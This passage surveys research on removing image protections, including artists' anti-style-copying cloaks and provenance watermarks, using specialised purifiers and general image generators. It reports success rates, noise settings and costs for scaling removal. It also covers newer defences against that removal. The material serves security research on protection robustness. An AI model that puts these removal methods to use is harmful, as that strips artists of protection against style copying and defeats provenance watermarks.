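The first effective removal methods were designed for particular kinds of protection. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes three that remove cloaks meant to prevent style copying. INSIGHT, from 2024, uses a camera photograph of the protected image as a record of what people see, then adjusts the protected image until the model's encoder and denoiser process it as they do the photograph.

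Noisy Upscaling, by Hönig, Rando and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and then runs a diffusion model that increases its resolution. The upscaler alone leaves the cloak in place. But it was trained on images with added noise, so it has learned to remove noise, and it removes much of the cloak along with the added noise.

LightShed, which Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, introduced, estimates the cloak and subtracts it. The protection tools are public, so anyone can run them on their own pictures and get matching pairs of clean and cloaked images. LightShed trains an autoencoder on such pairs to ignore the picture's content and reconstruct only the perturbation, δ̂. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the remaining steps. If the entropy of δ̂, a measure of how much information it contains,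 is above a threshold, LightShed treats the image as protected and computes

x_clean = x − δ̂

LightShed works because cloaks are more regular than the images they protect. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, it detected 99.98% of images protected by NightShade and flagged no clean ones. A single trained model could recognise several kinds of protection, but it might miss a cloak unlike any in its training data.

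### Removal with ordinary image generators

Pleimling and colleagues tested whether removal still requires such specialised methods. They gave five general-purpose models protected images and a short text instruction to remove noise. Four were open diffusion models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. These work much like DiffPure, but on latents instead of pixels. The fifth was GPT-4o's image generator, which the team used on fewer images because of its price.

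The study's eight case studies cover six protections, but not Glaze or PhotoGuard. Four of the case studies measure how well a protection survives. UnGANable is a cloak that stops a face-editing model from reproducing a person's face. SIREN adds a coating that a model learns during fine-tuning, so the owner can later prove that someone trained on the images. PRC and VINE are watermarks. In the table, successful removal gives a high figure for UnGANable and a low figure for the other three.

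| Protection | What the figure measures | No removal | DiffPure | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Faces reproduced | 0% | 48% | 63% | 76% |
| SIREN | Tests that traced the training images | 100% | 10% | 15% | 2% |
| PRC | Watermarks detected | 100% | 28% | 88% | 26% |
| VINE | Watermarks detected | 100% | 99% | 99% | 88% |

UnGANable was already a weak cloak, since a simple blur defeated it 63% of the time. SDXL did better than FLUX against the other three protections and reduced the figures for SIREN and PRC to zero, but it changed the images more than FLUX did.

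Pleimling and colleagues attribute part of their advantage over DiffPure to working in latent space, where compression discards some of the perturbation. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the models also differ in size, age and training data. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also works in latent space but did much worse than DiffPure on PRC.

Using a more capable model helped more than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning SDXL on pairs of protected and clean faces raised its success rate against UnGANable from 64% to 70%, but Stable Diffusion 3 reached 78% without this training.

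These are best-case results, because Pleimling and colleagues reported the most effective of eight text instructions and adjusted the amount of noise for each protection. With FLUX, increasing the noise in two steps reduced PRC's detection rate from 98% to 26% and then to 0.2%, while PSNR fell from 32.4 to 28.0 and then to 25.9 dB. Someone without access to the watermark detector wouldn't know when to stop adding noise, but someone copying an artist's style can judge by looking at the pictures the fine-tuned model produces.

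### Compared with the specialised methods

The other four case studies compare the general models with INSIGHT, Noisy Upscaling, LightShed and UnMarker. In the INSIGHT case study, Pleimling and colleagues purified 19 Van Gogh paintings protected by Mist, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them and generated 1,000 pictures. A classifier then ranked 40 art styles for each picture. Van Gogh's style was among the top three for 1.3% of pictures without purification, 48.2% with INSIGHT and 74.6% with FLUX.

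Guessing would put the right style in the top three 7.5% of the time, so FLUX restored a lot of the style. But the right style ranked first for only 4.1% of the FLUX pictures, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing. Without the same score for unprotected paintings, it is hard to tell how much of this shortfall comes from the remaining cloak.

Pleimling and colleagues compared UnMarker, a tool for removing watermarks, with the general models FLUX and GPT-4o on images with Tree-Ring watermarks. The better version of UnMarker left 90% of the watermarks detectable, compared with 79% for FLUX and 68% for GPT-4o. But when the team also cropped the images by 10%, UnMarker did better than GPT-4o, leaving 18% detectable compared with 56%.

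People judged the results of Noisy Upscaling and LightShed. Pleimling and colleagues protected 100 cat pictures with Mist, purified them, and used them in groups of five to train an image generator on their subject. Participants compared pairs of generated pictures for noise, visible faults, detail, realism and how well they showed a cat. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

On the questions about content, participants preferred GPT-4o's pictures to those from either specialised method in 87% to 100% of pairs. On most of these questions, they also preferred them to pictures from a generator that had learned from unprotected images. Participants preferred the unprotected version to LightShed's in more than 85% of pairs. This may be partly because the test used 256-pixel images, while LightShed's standard output is 512 pixels wide.

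The test is weaker evidence about whether Mist's protection was gone, because even without any removal, participants did not rate the content of pictures from Mist-protected images significantly worse than that of pictures from clean images. Either Mist gave little protection here, or the 20 pairs in this comparison were too few to detect its effect.

### What counts as a useful copy

Someone who purifies an image before classifying it needs the original content, but someone training a model may need only the style or the subject. Pleimling and colleagues therefore measured the usefulness of purified images in several ways. For UnGANable, they calculated the PSNR of purified faces against the originals. Purifying with Stable Diffusion 3 gave 31.5 dB, close to the cloaked image's 32.4 dB and well above DiffPure's 25.8 dB.

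The purified Van Gogh paintings had a PSNR of only 19.6 dB, meaning pixel values were typically off by about a tenth of the brightness range. This would be poor for a faithful copy, but the quality of the newly generated pictures matters more to someone copying the style. Pleimling and colleagues measured that quality with BRISQUE, which needs no original for comparison and gives better images lower scores. The score fell from 60.9 with Mist to 29.2 after INSIGHT and 22.7 after FLUX.

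GPT-4o sometimes made pictures look better than the originals. On a face-quality scale from 0 to 1, it raised the average score from 0.54 to 0.64. This score doesn't measure whether the details are correct, so it is more useful for training a generator than for getting an accurate portrait.

### Replies from the designers of protections

Newer protections withstand some kinds of editing and processing better. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) addresses editors who can choose any mask. If the editor keeps only a face and redraws the rest, the perturbation outside the face has no effect. A perturbation built for one mask can also fail when the editor draws a slightly different one.

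DiffusionGuard therefore varies the outline of the mask at random while it optimises the perturbation. It also takes advantage of how inpainting models work. They receive the kept region as an input and tend to copy it, so a recognisable face appears at the very first denoising step. DiffusionGuard attacks that step by maximising the size of the predicted noise:

‖e_θ(x_T, T, M, x + δ)‖²

Here x_T is pure noise, T is the first denoising step and M is the mask. Each update needs only one pass through the denoiser.

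Choi and colleagues tested 2,100 edits and scored how closely they followed the instructions. Edits of unprotected images scored about 24. When the edits used the same mask that was used to build the protection, PhotoGuard lowered the score by 3.23 points and DiffusionGuard by 5.45. With new masks, the reductions were 0.99 and 2.45. DiffusionGuard also protected better than earlier methods after three kinds of purification that don't use a diffusion model: JPEG compression, cropping and resizing, and AdverseCleaner, a program that filters out perturbations.

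DCT-Shield is designed to survive JPEG compression. JPEG stores an image as the rounded strengths of wave patterns, and DCT-Shield changes these rounded values by up to one step, so saving the image again at the same or higher quality leaves the changes largely intact. It chooses the changes that bring the encoder's latent as close to zero as possible.

Bala and colleagues tested it against JPEG compression at four quality levels, cropping and resizing, and AdverseCleaner. It kept more of its protection than earlier methods under JPEG compression and cropping. Against AdverseCleaner, it did better on two measures and about the same on a third. Human raters also found its perturbations less noticeable. They did not test it against a diffusion purifier.

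In *Anti-Inpainting*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2025) consider an editor who retries with new random noise. Their method disrupts features throughout the denoiser, not just its final output, and both widens and narrows the mask during optimisation. It also samples different starting noise and concentrates on cases where the protection is still weak.

Retrying the edit still weakened the protection. On the images Choi and colleagues used, Anti-Inpainting's score for how much of a person's facial identity survived the edit (lower is better) was 0.49 after one attempt. When Guo and colleagues took the best of five attempts, the score rose to 0.81, slightly worse than DiffusionGuard's 0.78. On a set of celebrity faces, Anti-Inpainting did better than the other methods even after 20 attempts. It also did best in tests against JPEG compression, resizing and reduced colour depth, but these tests again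 left out diffusion purifiers.

Surviving JPEG compression is weak evidence that a perturbation will survive diffusion purification. In Lin and colleagues' tests with web agents, perturbations built to survive compression survived JPEG far more often than they survived a four-step diffusion purifier. DiffusionGuard, DCT-Shield and Anti-Inpainting may therefore be much less resistant to diffusion purification than their published results suggest.

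Pleimling and colleagues tried to build protections that would survive their own purification method. They ran SDXL on the image after each update to an UnGANable cloak, so that the next update could respond to the purification. The cloak survived on only three of 17 images. A similar change to SIREN did not help. In both cases the optimisation stopped making progress, so the failures may be due as much to this procedure as to the limits of protection. The strongest attacks on DiffPure instead computed exact gradients through every denoising step and averaged them over many random runs.

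Smooth, low-frequency perturbations are more promising. They defeated DiffPure in Kassis and colleagues' tests, and VINE, which uses low frequencies, held up best against the image generators. But VINE's signal was concentrated near the edges of the picture, so cropping away 0.7% of the image reduced its detection rate to 7%.

### A published image cannot be updated

The owner of an image has to choose its protection before publishing it, but someone who wants to remove that protection can save a copy and wait for a better purifier. Uploading a version with stronger protection later doesn't change the copies people have already saved.

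Purification can be weak as a defence for a classifier but effective against cloaks because the perturbation and the purifier are chosen in a different order. An attacker who knows which purifier protects a classifier can design a perturbation to get through it. Someone removing a cloak chooses the purifier after the perturbation has been made. DiffPure did best in this second situation, when the perturbation's designer had not prepared for it.

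Pleimling and colleagues' results show that testing a protection only against an older model can make it seem more secure than it is. After purification with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the detector still found 88% of PRC watermarks. With the newer FLUX it found 26%, and using GPT-4o on 100 of the images where FLUX had failed brought this down to 6%.

A cloak can also stop working without purification, because it targets the models available when the owner made it. In Choi and colleagues' examples, PhotoGuard's protection failed when they switched to the next generation of Stable Diffusion's inpainting model. DiffusionGuard and Anti-Inpainting still worked after a similar change, but Guo and colleagues note that the two models in their test have the same architecture. A future editor may use a completely different encoder.

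A cloak would protect an image permanently only if it disrupted every later model and survived every later purifier, which no experiment can establish in advance. Testing against the best current image generators can still reveal protections that have already failed, and Pleimling and colleagues recommend it for all new designs.

### What protection can still do

A cloak can still stop someone who doesn't know about it or who gives up after one failed edit. It offers less protection against someone determined to misuse a particular photograph, who needs to purify only one image and can try several models. Removing a cloak also no longer takes much skill. The University of Cambridge quotes Foerster as saying that artists should know "they are still at risk".

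Cloaks may be more useful against large-scale scraping, because purification takes processor time for every image. If purifying one image takes a second on a graphics processor, purifying five billion would take about 158 years of processor time, or 58 days on 1,000 processors. This would be expensive, but a large company could afford it.

A detector such as LightShed would reduce processing time by finding the images that need purification. If 1% of the pictures were cloaked, purifying only those would take the same 1,000 processors about 14 hours, plus the time to scan the collection. The scraper could also discard the cloaked pictures, which is what many of their owners want. Cloaks would then work as a request not to use the image, but only if the scraper chose to respect it or decided that removing the cloaks wasn't worth the effort.
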